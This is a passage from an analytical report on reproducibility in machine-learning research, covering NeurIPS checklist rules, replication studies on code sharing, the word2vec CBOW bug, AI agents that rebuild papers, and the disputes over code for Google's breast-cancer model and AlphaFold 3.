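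The organisers wrote that "At this stage, we do not have concluding evidence" that the program affects the quality of papers. They also did not yet know how accurate authors' checklist answers were or what long-term value the released code would have. They noted that submissions had grown by nearly 40%, so the new demands had not driven authors away. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that submissions had been growing at about that rate for five years, which supports this modest claim.

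### From the 2019 form to the 2026 rules

NeurIPS (2020) kept the code policy for a second year and extended it to papers that introduced a new data set. It again accepted rewritten code and did not enforce the policy. It also said that a good release contains the training and evaluation code, the software dependencies, instructions for reproducing the main result, and a pre-trained model. The 2019 policy had not mentioned trained models.

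The 2020 conference also began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work on society, and set up an ethics review. The following year the programme chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, combined these concerns with the reproducibility items in a single NeurIPS Paper Checklist. They explain that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The chairs put the questions in the paper template so that authors would see them while there was still time to act on them. Authors could answer "no", and the chairs planned to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations. Some of the wording came straight from the 2019 checklist.

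ICML (2023) based its paper guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for conferences on language technology, has a similar checklist covering the code, data and models that authors use or create.

NeurIPS was less consistent about where the checklist answers went. NeurIPS (2023) told authors of accepted papers that they did not need to include a checklist because that year's PDF had none, though it still offered guidance on filling one in. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2024) required the checklist in the submitted file.

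In 2024 NeurIPS offered authors a free check of their checklist answers by a language model. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports on this trial, in which the model compared submissions with the conference's standards and only the authors saw the results. The trial is relevant to one of the questions left open in 2019, whether authors' answers are accurate. But because reviewers did not see the results, authors could leave wrong answers uncorrected.

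The NeurIPS (2026) checklist template has 16 questions. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify each answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review, asks reviewers to treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation, and publishes the final answers with the paper. The statistics question now has detailed guidance on error bars, which asks authors to say which sources of variation the bars capture. The template also asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts.

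NeurIPS has softened its wording on code. It "expected" authors to submit code in 2019, but under the current guidelines they are "strongly encouraged" to do so. The guidelines keep the allowances for special hardware and non-free libraries. They ask for more in one respect, because they describe the code as producing the paper's result and no longer mention a rewritten substitute. The handbook from NeurIPS (2026) also encourages authors to upload code with their first submission so that reviewers can assess the work, whereas in 2019 the organisers kept code out of the reviewers' assessment.

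The rules are stricter when the code or data is the paper's main contribution. NeurIPS (2026) required submissions to its evaluations and data sets track to include data and code by 6 May, the deadline for the full paper. In the main track, reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark.

### Open code and safeguards on the same form

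By 2026 the checklist also covers the risk of misuse, which version 1.2 did not. One question in the NeurIPS template is whether the paper provides open access to its data and code, with instructions good enough to reproduce the main results. Another is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models that have a high risk of misuse, such as pre-trained language models and image generators. Under the guidance, such models should be released with controls on their use, such as requiring users to accept usage guidelines, restricting access or adding safety filters. Authors who collected data from the internet should explain how they avoided releasing unsafe images.

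NeurIPS separates reproducibility from release, so an author with a risky model can satisfy both questions. A third question is whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, and here a "no" will count against an experimental paper. But NeurIPS requires only "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which can be code, detailed instructions, a downloadable copy of the weights, or access to a model that the authors host. For closed models, the guidance explicitly allows authors to limit access, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results.

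Suppose a company submits a paper on a language model that could help criminals write convincing scam emails. It lets registered researchers query the model but withholds the weights and training code. It can answer "yes" on reproducibility by describing this access, "no" on open code with a short justification, and "yes" on safeguards by describing the registration and its filters. The guidelines, in a copy that NeurIPS had online in April 2026, list "no because the code is proprietary" as an acceptable answer to the question on code, so the proprietary-software objection of 2019 has become a standard reply.

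The paper's claim then determines what outsiders can check. If the company reports a benchmark score, registered researchers can run the benchmark and compare, provided the hosted model has not changed since. If the company claims that a new training method caused the improvement, researchers would have to train one model with the method and one without it. For that they need at least a full description of the training and suitable data, not just access to the finished model. NeurIPS leaves reviewers to decide whether the access offered is adequate for the claim.

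The NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which authors must also follow, has the same two aims. It calls for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, such as making users agree to a code of conduct. Under it, authors who release artefacts should also provide the information people need to understand them, including code, weights and hyperparameters, so that outsiders can audit them. These aims are compatible for a model that stays on the authors' servers, but they are harder to reconcile once the weights are public, because anyone with a copy can ignore the code of conduct and remove any filters.

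NeurIPS can enforce its code of ethics with penalties that include withdrawing a paper. Reviewers flag suspected breaches and ethics reviewers comment on them, but only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, which they reserve for extreme cases. In 2023, the first year with a separate category for failing to comply with the code, reviewers used it for 53 main-track papers, according to NeurIPS (2023). The code also covers matters such as privacy and the pay of research participants, so it is unclear how many of those papers were flagged for a risky release.

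## Replication studies: does sharing code help?

The NeurIPS organisers asked authors for code because they expected it to make results easier to check, but they had little evidence of how much it helped. Several groups have since looked for evidence, some by trying to reproduce many papers and comparing the successes with the failures, and others by counting how many authors shared code and examining whether conference rules had changed that.

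### One researcher, 255 papers

Edward Raff, of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, spent years writing his own versions of published algorithms, most of them for a software library he maintains. (He later wrote the critique of released code with Farris.) *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) analyses his attempts at 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote the code himself, apart from standard libraries, and excluded any paper if he had seen its authors' code before reproducing its results.

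Raff counted a paper as a success if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large improvements he only required the same order of magnitude, so if a paper claimed a 700-fold speed-up, 300-fold was enough. By this standard he succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. Other people might do better or worse, because Raff made all the attempts himself, chose papers that interested him, and could also consult lecture notes for some well-known algorithms.

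He also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones correlated with successful reproduction. Papers that stated their hyperparameters were reproduced more often, and those with many equations per page less often. He never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers, although he had access to one. Readability had the strongest correlation with success, but he measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete implementation, so it partly measures how hard the paper was to reproduce.

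Raff found no significant relationship between whether authors had released code and whether he could reproduce their paper (p = 0.213). He never used the authors' code, so he could not measure how much it would have helped him. He tested whether authors who release code also write papers that others can reproduce without it. He thought such authors might leave details out of the paper because readers can find them in the code, or might care more about reproducibility and explain more. His data don't clearly support either possibility.

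Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and received at least one reply for 26 of them. He reproduced 22 of those 26 papers (85%), but only one of the 24 whose authors did not reply (4%). He reproduced 46% of the 50 papers overall, compared with 68% of the papers whose authors he did not contact, which suggests that he mostly wrote when he was stuck. The replies may have supplied details missing from the papers. But authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff says that getting a reply may have motivated him to keep trying.

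A paper that one person can't reproduce in a month may yield after a year, so Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, reanalysed the data by time taken. He could date 90 of his successes. Half took less than about 54 days from start to finish, but the average was 219 days because a few took years. These are calendar days, and he was often working on other things. He used a method from medicine that estimates how quickly patients die, with a successful reproduction in place of a death:

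λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × exp(x · β)

Here λ is the rate at which papers not yet reproduced get reproduced at time t, λ₀ is a baseline rate, x is the list of a paper's features, and β is the weight of each feature. For released code, β was 0.42, so papers with code were reproduced at exp(0.42) ≈ 1.5 times the rate of papers without it. The standard error was 0.31, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 2.8 for that ratio. Papers by authors who shared code may therefore be much easier to rebuild from the text alone, or slightly harder. Raff had to guess how long he had spent on the failures, and he warns against treating the results as definitive.

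### Thirty highly cited studies

To measure how much sharing code helps, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, set out to replicate the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight of the 30 because these needed new data or special hardware. Of the remaining 22, they found both the data and the original code for seven and only the data for 15.

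They spent up to 40 hours of focused work on each paper. When they had the authors' code, they used it and wrote only the missing parts. Otherwise, they built the method from its description. They did not contact the authors because they thought the paper should contain everything necessary. They defined an experiment as one method run on one data set, and accepted a result if it matched the original or led to the same conclusion.

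| What the authors shared | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

At least part of the result held up for six of the seven papers with code and data (86%) and for five of the 15 with data only (33%). This is the most direct evidence in favour of releasing code, but the team did not finish all the experiments for any of the seven papers with code. For XGBoost, a widely used prediction method, they completed two of four experiments, and both agreed with the original. For another of the seven, on judging image quality, they completed one of ten. The 86% is therefore the share of papers with code for which the team got at least one experiment to agree within 40 hours.

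The gap could also be partly luck. If code made no difference and the 11 successes fell at random among the 22 papers, six or more would be among the seven with code about 3% of the time. A result this lopsided in either direction would occur about 6% of the time, just missing the usual 5% threshold for significance. Even if the gap is real, the code may not have caused all of it, since researchers careful enough to publish their code may also run more reliable experiments.

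Gundersen and colleagues also list 20 kinds of problem they met. Data problems were associated with failure. In five studies, the data set they found online did not match the one in the paper, and none of the five succeeded. Poorly documented or incomplete code seemed not to matter as long as authors shared some. That finding is weaker than it looks, because the team could notice such faults only in papers with released code, and they succeeded with six of those seven anyway. Two papers came with compiled programs, which people can run but not read, and neither succeeded.

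Other teams have had less success with released code. Gundersen and colleagues cite Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), who could reproduce only two of the eight language-processing papers they tried, even though all eight had open code and data. Two other teams that ran the original code could repeat 26% and 32% of the studies they selected. These rates may be lower partly because the teams applied different standards, since reaching a paper's conclusion is easier than matching its numbers. The 86% figure is therefore not a safe estimate of how often released code works.

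### Counting code in 56,800 papers

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), including Gundersen, used that figure to estimate how reproducible AI research has become. They gave a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text of 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The model answered yes-or-no questions about each paper, such as whether it linked to code or described the hardware. They then analysed the 52,328 papers that the model classed as empirical.

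The share of papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share using open data rose from 68% to 91%. The share with both rose from 11% to 64%. The team checked the model's answers on 160 random papers. About one in nine of the papers the model marked as having open code did not have it, so the 69% may be slightly too high.

"Open code" here means only that the paper mentions a link. The model didn't open the links, so an empty page would count the same as a complete program. Links can also stop working. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes the loss of Papers with Code, a website that connected papers to benchmark results and to code, including independent reimplementations. It joined Facebook AI in 2019 with an assurance that it would remain neutral, open and free, and disappeared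 in mid-2025. Many of its links came from third parties and were lost.

To estimate how many of the 2024 papers outsiders could reproduce, Coakley and colleagues applied Gundersen's success rates to the 64% of papers that shared code and data and the 27% that shared only data:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64

The 64% estimate happens to equal the share of papers with code and data. Nobody reproduced any of the papers for this estimate, and most of it depends on the 6-of-7 result, for which the usual 95% interval is about 49% to 97%. The table shows how the estimate changes with the rate assumed for papers with code and data if the rate for papers with only data stays at 33%.

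| Assumed success rate with code and data | Estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|
| 25% (the eight language-processing papers) | 25% |
| 49% (bottom of the interval) | 40% |
| 71% (if one more of the seven had failed) | 55% |
| 86% (six of seven) | 64% |
| 97% (top of the interval) | 71% |

One different outcome among seven papers would have moved the estimate for the field by nine points. The data-only rate is also uncertain, with an interval from 15% to 58%. If both rates were at the bottom of their ranges, the estimate would be 35%, and if both were at the top, it would be 78%. Coakley and colleagues plot an interval around their estimate, which they call highly uncertain.

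The calculation also affects the reported trend. The team estimates that the reproducible share rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They say that papers with private data can be excluded, but they divide by all empirical papers, which in effect counts those papers as failures. Leaving them out of the total as well changes the estimates to about 42% and 70%, so the share still rises but no longer doubles. Because the calculation uses the same two success rates for every year, the estimate can only rise when authors share more. It doesn't measure whether sharing made papers more reproducible.

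Coakley and colleagues suggest that the most direct improvement would come from the 27% of papers that use open data but share no code. If sharing code raised their success rate from 33% to 86%, the 2024 estimate would rise by about 14 points. That assumes the code accounts for the whole gap between the two groups, which seven papers are not enough to show.

### Before and after the checklists

Code sharing grew over the same decade in which conferences introduced reproducibility checklists. To test whether the checklists contributed, Coakley and colleagues fitted one trend line to the years before each conference's checklist and another to the years after. They expected the second line to be steeper if the checklist worked. The table gives the slopes in percentage points a year.

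| Conference and year | Open code, before | Open code, after | Hardware, before | Hardware, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2019 | 5.04 | 4.91 | 0.81 | 11.74 |
| AAAI, 2021 | 4.47 | 4.42 | 1.05 | 1.92 |
| IJCAI, 2021 | 4.80 | 5.20 | −0.34 | 1.23 |
| ICLR, 2022 (optional statement) | 4.92 | 0.00 | 1.62 | 2.17 |
| ICML, 2023 | 5.67 | 1.42 | 1.56 | 7.35 |

The share of NeurIPS papers with open code was already growing by about five percentage points a year before 2019, and it kept growing at nearly the same rate afterward. This makes it less likely that the 2019 policy and checklist caused that year's high rate of code release. Across seven kinds of information and five conferences, 15 of the 35 slopes were steeper after the checklist, slightly fewer than expected by chance (p = 0.84).

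Descriptions of hardware are the exception. At NeurIPS they increased with a slope of 11.74 points a year, which adds up to almost 59 points between 2019 and 2024. This is probably because naming the computers takes one sentence, whereas releasing code takes work and sometimes an employer's permission. A checklist could therefore work well for reminding authors to include an easy detail, and much less well for getting them to do something that takes more effort.

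Some of the jump may come from how reporting was measured, though. In 2024, NeurIPS required authors to include the completed checklist in the submitted file. If they left it in the published version, the language model may have counted their checklist answer about hardware as part of the paper. The rise in hardware reporting also sped up a little at ICLR, whose optional statement did not cover hardware.

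The test has weaknesses that could hide a real effect. A checklist might cause a single jump in its first year, which would fall in the gap between the two lines and leave both slopes unchanged. At ICML the second line covers only two years, so its slope is the difference between 2023 and 2024. Growth must also slow as a practice becomes nearly universal, so open data could not have kept growing by 3.5 points a year once it was at 91%. And researchers submit to several of these conferences, so a habit learned at NeurIPS could raise the figures elsewhere before those conferences had their own checklists. The evidence counts against a large, lasting effect on code sharing, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

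Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to a similar checklist, which language-technology conferences introduced in 2020. The responses came from authors at four conferences in 2020 and 2021. The researchers compared the accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018 that an earlier team had checked by hand. Authors reported eight of ten kinds of information more often after the checklist was introduced. But the later figures are authors' own claims, which tend to be generous, while the earlier ones come from people reading the papers.

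Only 46% of submissions claimed to link to code. Magnusson and colleagues calculate that the true figure might be about 33% if authors overstated code sharing as much as they did at NeurIPS in 2019. They saw no sign that code sharing grew during the period, although the period was little more than a year.

Reviewers at two of the conferences also rated how reproducible each paper seemed, from one to five. Papers with linked code scored 0.30 points higher than those without, the largest gap for any item on the form, yet the two groups were accepted at nearly the same rate. These scores are impressions, because reviewers did not have to reproduce anything. Papers whose authors answered "yes" to every item were accepted less often than expected from the general pattern, and the researchers suspect that some of these authors simply ticked every box.

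### The word2vec bug

Raff and Farris's main worry is that released code can hide errors. Their example, word2vec, includes a bug whose effects are now well documented.

Word2vec, which turns words into lists of numbers called vectors, has two versions. Skip-gram predicts the words around a given word. Continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. Word2vec's creators reported that CBOW tended to give worse vectors than skip-gram, and later researchers found the same.

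*Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram* (2020) traces this to a likely mistake in the official program and in two other popular libraries, Gensim and fastText. When CBOW averages the vectors of, say, ten surrounding words, each contributes a tenth of the average, so each should receive a tenth of the correction after a wrong prediction. The official program gave each one the full correction. With the bug fixed, CBOW was fully competitive with Skip-gram and many times faster to train.

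This supports Raff and Farris. Re-running the official code would have reproduced the faulty comparison. People who translated the code into other languages could copy the bug, and Raff and Farris say that most study of word2vec used the original program or such translations. Somebody working only from the paper might have derived the correct update, got better results for CBOW than the paper reported, and asked why. But researchers could trace the bug, like the mismatch between the code and the paper, because the program was public.

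The evidence is against Raff and Farris's other claim, that withholding code pushes authors to explain a method properly. They mention paragraph2vec, a follow-up that represents whole passages of text, as another method that nobody has reproduced. Gundersen and colleagues tried it as one of their 22 studies, found no original code, and completed none of its three experiments after spending the full 40 hours. The missing code apparently didn't lead to a clearer description, and it didn't stop the paper from becoming one of the ten most cited empirical AI papers of 2014.

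They argue more generally that releasing code creates a moral hazard. Authors who release code can leave awkward details out of the paper, and reviewers can see that a program runs without checking that it does what the paper describes. If this were common, papers with released code should be harder to rebuild from the text. Raff's 255 papers are a reasonable test, and they show no such pattern. If anything, papers with code were rebuilt slightly faster. But all 255 date from 2017 or earlier, before conferences began pressing authors for code, so the temptation to rely on it may have grown since.

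Even without the moral hazard argument, there is a case for reimplementation, because re-running code repeats its errors. Raff and Farris cite work from the 1990s by Les Hatton, who found more than one fault per 150 lines of scientific software. When he ran independent programs for the same calculation on identical inputs, their answers agreed to only one significant figure.

A reproducible result can also rest on an unfair comparison. Raff cites Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), who tried to reproduce 18 papers on recommendation systems that use neural networks. They reproduced seven, but found that better-tuned baselines could beat six of those. Still, they had to run the new methods to make that comparison.

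Raff and Farris oppose making code release compulsory, but they don't oppose release itself. They want conferences to reward reproduction work with its own tracks, as NeurIPS has done for 2026. Their evidence is enough to show that conferences shouldn't treat a link to code as proof that a result is sound, but not that authors should keep their code private.

### AI agents that rebuild papers

Much of the case for releasing code is that rebuilding a method without it takes too long. Forty hours was not enough to reproduce most of the papers Gundersen tried, and Raff's slowest successful reproduction took four and a half years of on-and-off work. If AI agents can write the missing code quickly, outsiders may need the original code less.

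Researchers have built tests of how well AI agents reproduce papers with and without the original code. In PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, agents have to rebuild 20 papers from the ICML 2024 conference without using the authors' code, and earn marks for each part they get right. The best agent in the original test earned 21% of the marks. In CORE-Bench, from 2024, agents receive the authors' code and data for 90 papers and must re-run them and answer questions about the results. The best agent in the original test solved 21% of the hardest tasks. The two scores measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Both come from models several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

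Better agents would remove only some of the obstacles to replication. Raff thinks his own attempts failed mainly because of unclear notation, missing steps, equations given without their derivatives, and missing hyperparameters. An agent can work out the derivatives and try several readings of an unclear sentence. A missing hyperparameter is harder, because the agent has to find it by running experiments. Suppose a paper reports 85% accuracy, and an agent tries 40 settings until one gives 85%. This shows that some setting produces the number, which is weaker than showing that the paper's method does. If no setting works, the original code would help to explain the failure.

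Agents also don't make large experiments affordable or private data public. Some of the most common problems in Gundersen's study were with the data, such as finding a different version of the data set than the paper used, and a better programmer would not have solved them.

It is also hard to be sure that an agent has worked from the paper alone. López-Moreno and colleagues propose that journals award separate badges for successful re-runs and successful independent reimplementations. A reimplementation would not count as independent if a coding agent rewrote the program from the original repository, and researchers would have to declare any access to the original code. They admit that independence is hard to judge when the code is public.

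Declarations can't cover a model's training data. Coakley and colleagues note that the language models they tested had almost certainly trained on the papers they were analysing. The models had probably trained on much public code too. An agent asked to write CBOW from the paper might reproduce the bug in the official program because many public copies contain it. The rebuilt program would then agree with the original because both had the same bug. A human who has used the library could make the same mistake, but thousands of agents running on the same model could all make it.

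Agents may be more useful for reading released code than for replacing it. Raff and Farris object that people find programs harder to understand than well-written prose, so few reviewers will check that a program matches its paper. An agent could compare the two line by line for every submission with little effort, though somebody would still have to confirm what it found. This only works if the authors release the code. Anyone can now check the official word2vec program against its paper, but Gundersen and colleagues found no original paragraph2vec program to check.

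## Two Nature papers published without code

NeurIPS lets authors withhold their code if they explain why. In 2020 and 2024, the journal Nature accepted such an explanation for a prominent paper from Google, and both times other scientists objected publicly. The first paper described a program that looks for breast cancer in X-rays. The second introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that attach to them. Google defended keeping the first program private but released much of AlphaFold 3 six months after publication.

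### A program that outperformed radiologists

Breast-screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms. Radiologists reading these X-rays, called mammograms, miss some cancers (false negatives) and send some healthy women for further tests (false positives). In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues reported that a Google program made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Nature published the paper on 1 January 2020, according to AuntMinnie's *Researchers push back on Google breast cancer AI study*.

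The program has three neural networks. One examines individual lesions (suspicious spots), another examines each breast, and the third examines the whole set of images. Each network gives a cancer risk score between 0 and 1, and the program averages the three scores.

McKinney and colleagues tested the program on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the US, none of which they had used to develop it. In the US, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the program's false-positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists' and its false-negative rate was 9.4 points lower. In the UK, where two radiologists read each one, these rates were 1.2 and 2.7 points lower than the first reader's. The program did not outperform the UK readers' joint decision, but it stayed within the five-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

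The 2.7-point difference amounts to about 11 of the 414 UK women who had cancer, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 8.5 points. The program may therefore have missed slightly more cancers than the first reader did, although the paper's abstract lists the figure as a reduction. If the researchers had published the program's score and the eventual diagnosis for each woman, anyone could have recalculated the result without the mammograms.

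Machines made by Hologic produced 95% of the UK images and 99% of the US ones. McKinney and colleagues recommended that future research test the program on other manufacturers' machines, but hospitals that owned such machines could not do this themselves because they did not have the program.

The researchers said they could not release the training code because it had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They pointed to two public software libraries they had used, and said their supplementary methods gave enough detail for others to rebuild the program without Google's software. They had used the US images under a licence and could not share them, but other researchers could apply for access to the UK database.

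### Half the settings were missing

A group of critics checked whether that description was detailed enough. They sent their comment to Nature within a month, and the journal published it on 14 October 2020. Pineau was one of the authors. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, listed the hyperparameters that an outsider would need to train each of the three networks:

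| Setting | Lesion network | Breast network | Whole-case network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (the size of each step) | missing | 0.0001 | missing |
| Learning-rate schedule (how the step size changes) | missing | stated | missing |
| Optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) | stochastic gradient descent with momentum | Adam | missing |
| Momentum (how much of each step carries over to the next) | missing | not applicable | not applicable |
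| Batch size (examples per step) | 4 | unclear | 2 |
| Epochs (passes through the training data) | missing | 120,000 | missing |

Eight of the 16 settings that apply are missing and one is unclear. Momentum may be a ninth missing setting, because the critics marked it as not applicable to the whole-case network without knowing that network's optimizer.

An outside team that wanted to rebuild the lesion network would have to guess four settings. Testing every combination of five values for each setting would require 625 training runs.

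Google also left out the settings for data augmentation, in which the training program randomly alters images so that the network sees more variety. Haibe-Kains and colleagues warned that these alterations can considerably affect performance. VentureBeat's *Google's breast cancer-predicting AI research is useless without transparency, critics say* also reports a concern that augmentation might have produced several copies of the same patient and biased the results. Such copies could change what the networks learned, and outsiders could not tell whether there were any. Copies in the training data would not by themselves inflate the test scores, because the researchers tested the program on women whose images they had held back.

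The critics argued that outsiders could not check Google's results for errors, and that withholding the materials had turned a scientific paper into "a promotion of a closed technology". They did not find an error themselves. They also warned that when prominent studies lack code and data, hospitals may run clinical trials that are unjustified or even harmful.

One objection to that warning is that a clinical trial is itself a check. A hospital that runs the program on new patients and compares its decisions with later diagnoses learns whether the program works, which matters more to patients than whether another laboratory can retrain it. McKinney and colleagues called for such trials. But a trial is a slow and expensive way to find a programming mistake that somebody could have caught by reading the code, and patients bear the risk in the meantime.

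### Google's reply

Nature also published a reply from Google's researchers. According to The Batch's *Pushing for Reproducible Research*, they said keeping the model private was part of "a sustainable venture to promote a vibrant ecosystem that supports future innovation". They called the omitted training details "of scant scientific value and limited utility to researchers outside our organization", and said they had withheld the private data to protect patients. Wright (2020) adds in *Google's AI cancer-spotting claims under microscope* that they wanted to protect the AI from attacks.

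The commercial reason was new. The paper's statement on code had mentioned only the difficulty of separating the program from Google's internal systems, an engineering problem. The critics replied that Google could publish the code with documentation even if nobody else could run it. NeurIPS had accepted incomplete code on similar grounds in 2019.

The claim of scant scientific value is only partly convincing. Code that spreads work across Google's data centres would be of little use to a hospital laboratory, but learning rates are useful to anyone who trains a network. Raff found he could reproduce papers more often when they stated their hyperparameters.

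The risk of attacks is a reason to withhold the trained model's weights. Somebody who has a copy can make small changes to an image until the model misreads it, then use the same trick on a hospital that relies on the model. This risk is a much weaker reason to withhold the training settings or the list of scores for each woman.

### AlphaFold 3 and the ten-a-day server

On 8 May 2024, Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off that uses the model to discover drugs. A protein is a chain that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes so well that it changed structural biology, and its code was public. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs.

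DeepMind did not release code for the new model. It offered a website, AlphaFold Server, where people could request predictions for non-commercial purposes. It also included pseudocode with the paper, which is an outline of a program's steps that people can read but computers can't run.

Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They wrote that the server allowed only ten predictions a day and did not accept new organic molecules of the kind chemists design as drugs. Outsiders therefore could not test one of the paper's central claims, that AlphaFold 3 could predict how such molecules bind. The scientists estimated that turning the pseudocode into a working program of similar quality would take months. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

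One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for Nature. The letter says he repeatedly asked for the code during the review but did not get it. This made the dispute partly about peer review, since Dunbrack had to judge the model's performance without being able to run it.

The daily limit is the easier problem to get around. At ten predictions a day, a test on 1,000 structures would take one person 100 days. A reader of Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) commented that a dozen students could run about 7,000 predictions a month. The reader assumed 20 predictions a day each. With the limit of ten, the total would be about 3,600, still enough for a serious test. But extra accounts don't help with molecules that the server doesn't accept.

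Wankowicz and colleagues wanted more than verification, writing that science depends on people being able to "evaluate, use, and build upon" earlier work. They praised AlphaFold 2 mostly for the uses others had found for its code, such as designing new proteins. A larger quota and a wider choice of molecules would have let outsiders check AlphaFold 3's predictions but not modify the program.

### Nature's explanation

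Nature's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal has a long-standing policy of encouraging authors to make data and code available "upon reasonable request". She said Nature weighs many factors when it accepts exceptions, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". In such cases it works with authors on alternatives, such as pseudocode, which reviewers receive during peer review.

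Biosecurity is a plausible concern, because a model that predicts how molecules bind to proteins could help somebody design a toxin as well as a drug. Google DeepMind published *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) on the day the Nature paper appeared. But *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, expresses doubt that biosecurity was DeepMind's reason for withholding the code, since the company had not explicitly said so.

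DeepMind's stated reason was commercial. It first described the server as the right balance between access for research and its commercial interests, according to Nature's own news report, which Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* quotes. The ban on new molecules fits either a safety or a commercial reason, since it would hinder someone designing a toxin and also stop rivals from using the server to do the same work as Isomorphic Labs.

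Pseudocode is also an odd remedy for a biosecurity risk, because if it is good enough for honest scientists to rebuild the model, a well-funded attacker can rebuild it too. Pseudocode that isn't good enough for that does little for reproducibility. It does offer some protection by slowing attackers down and shutting out those without much computing power, but it slows down people who want to check the paper just as much.

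The signatories accused Nature of applying its rules unequally. They pointed to the journal's written policies on giving code to reviewers and releasing it with papers, and suspected that Nature had given a famous company an exemption it would not give an ordinary laboratory. Two papers from one company aren't enough to establish this without figures on how often Nature exempts others. In both cases, though, Nature accepted a written description instead of the code it would normally expect.

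Wankowicz and colleagues thought that the amount DeepMind disclosed would suit "an announcement on a company website", and the ASBMB piece suggested a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) or a blog post. A commenter at Retraction Watch, however, preferred that companies publish with restrictions rather than keep their advances secret. A Nature paper goes through peer review, unlike a blog post, but readers assume that the reviewers could examine everything important. Nature could have kept the benefits of review and prevented that assumption by stating in the paper that its reviewers had not had the code.

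### The release of November 2024

DeepMind changed its mind quickly. After more than 500 people signed the letter, researchers at DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

The AlphaFold 3 code was released on 11 November 2024, according to an update to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, and only on request. In *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, Goddard (2024) told fellow users of molecular software to expect to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval.

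This arrangement falls between ordinary structured access and an open-weight release. Approved academics have a copy of the weights and can run the model as often as they like, including on molecules the server would have refused, but DeepMind still decides who gets a copy. Its terms exclude scientists at drug companies, who are among the best placed to test the model's predictions about drugs against laboratory results, because they have measured structures that nobody else has seen.

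The release addressed the letter's main complaint about verification. An academic could now predict how new molecules bind and compare the predictions with experiments. Google's announcement mentions only model code and weights, though, so academics may still be unable to check how DeepMind trained the model.

### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

Callaway (2024) reported in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*, a Nature news item of 6 June, that researchers outside DeepMind were already trying to make fully accessible versions. Boltz, Chai, Protenix and OpenFold3 are attempts to build a model of the same kind.

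Outside teams could try to reproduce AlphaFold 3 because its training data was public. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* notes that both AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 were trained on protein structures in publicly available databases. Even with every hyperparameter, a team trying to reproduce Google's breast-cancer program would have lacked the US mammograms and would have had to apply for the UK ones.

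These rebuilds are some evidence for Raff and Farris's view that competent people can reconstruct a method from a good description, without the original code. They also show how hard that is. Wankowicz and colleagues had pointed out that training such models was becoming too expensive for universities.

A rebuilt model can't replace the original for checking the original paper's results. If a rebuild scores lower than the AlphaFold 3 paper reports, somebody has to run both models on the same structures to find out why, and until November 2024 outsiders could run AlphaFold 3 only through the server. In their letter, Wankowicz and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully validate a reimplementation while access to the original was so limited.

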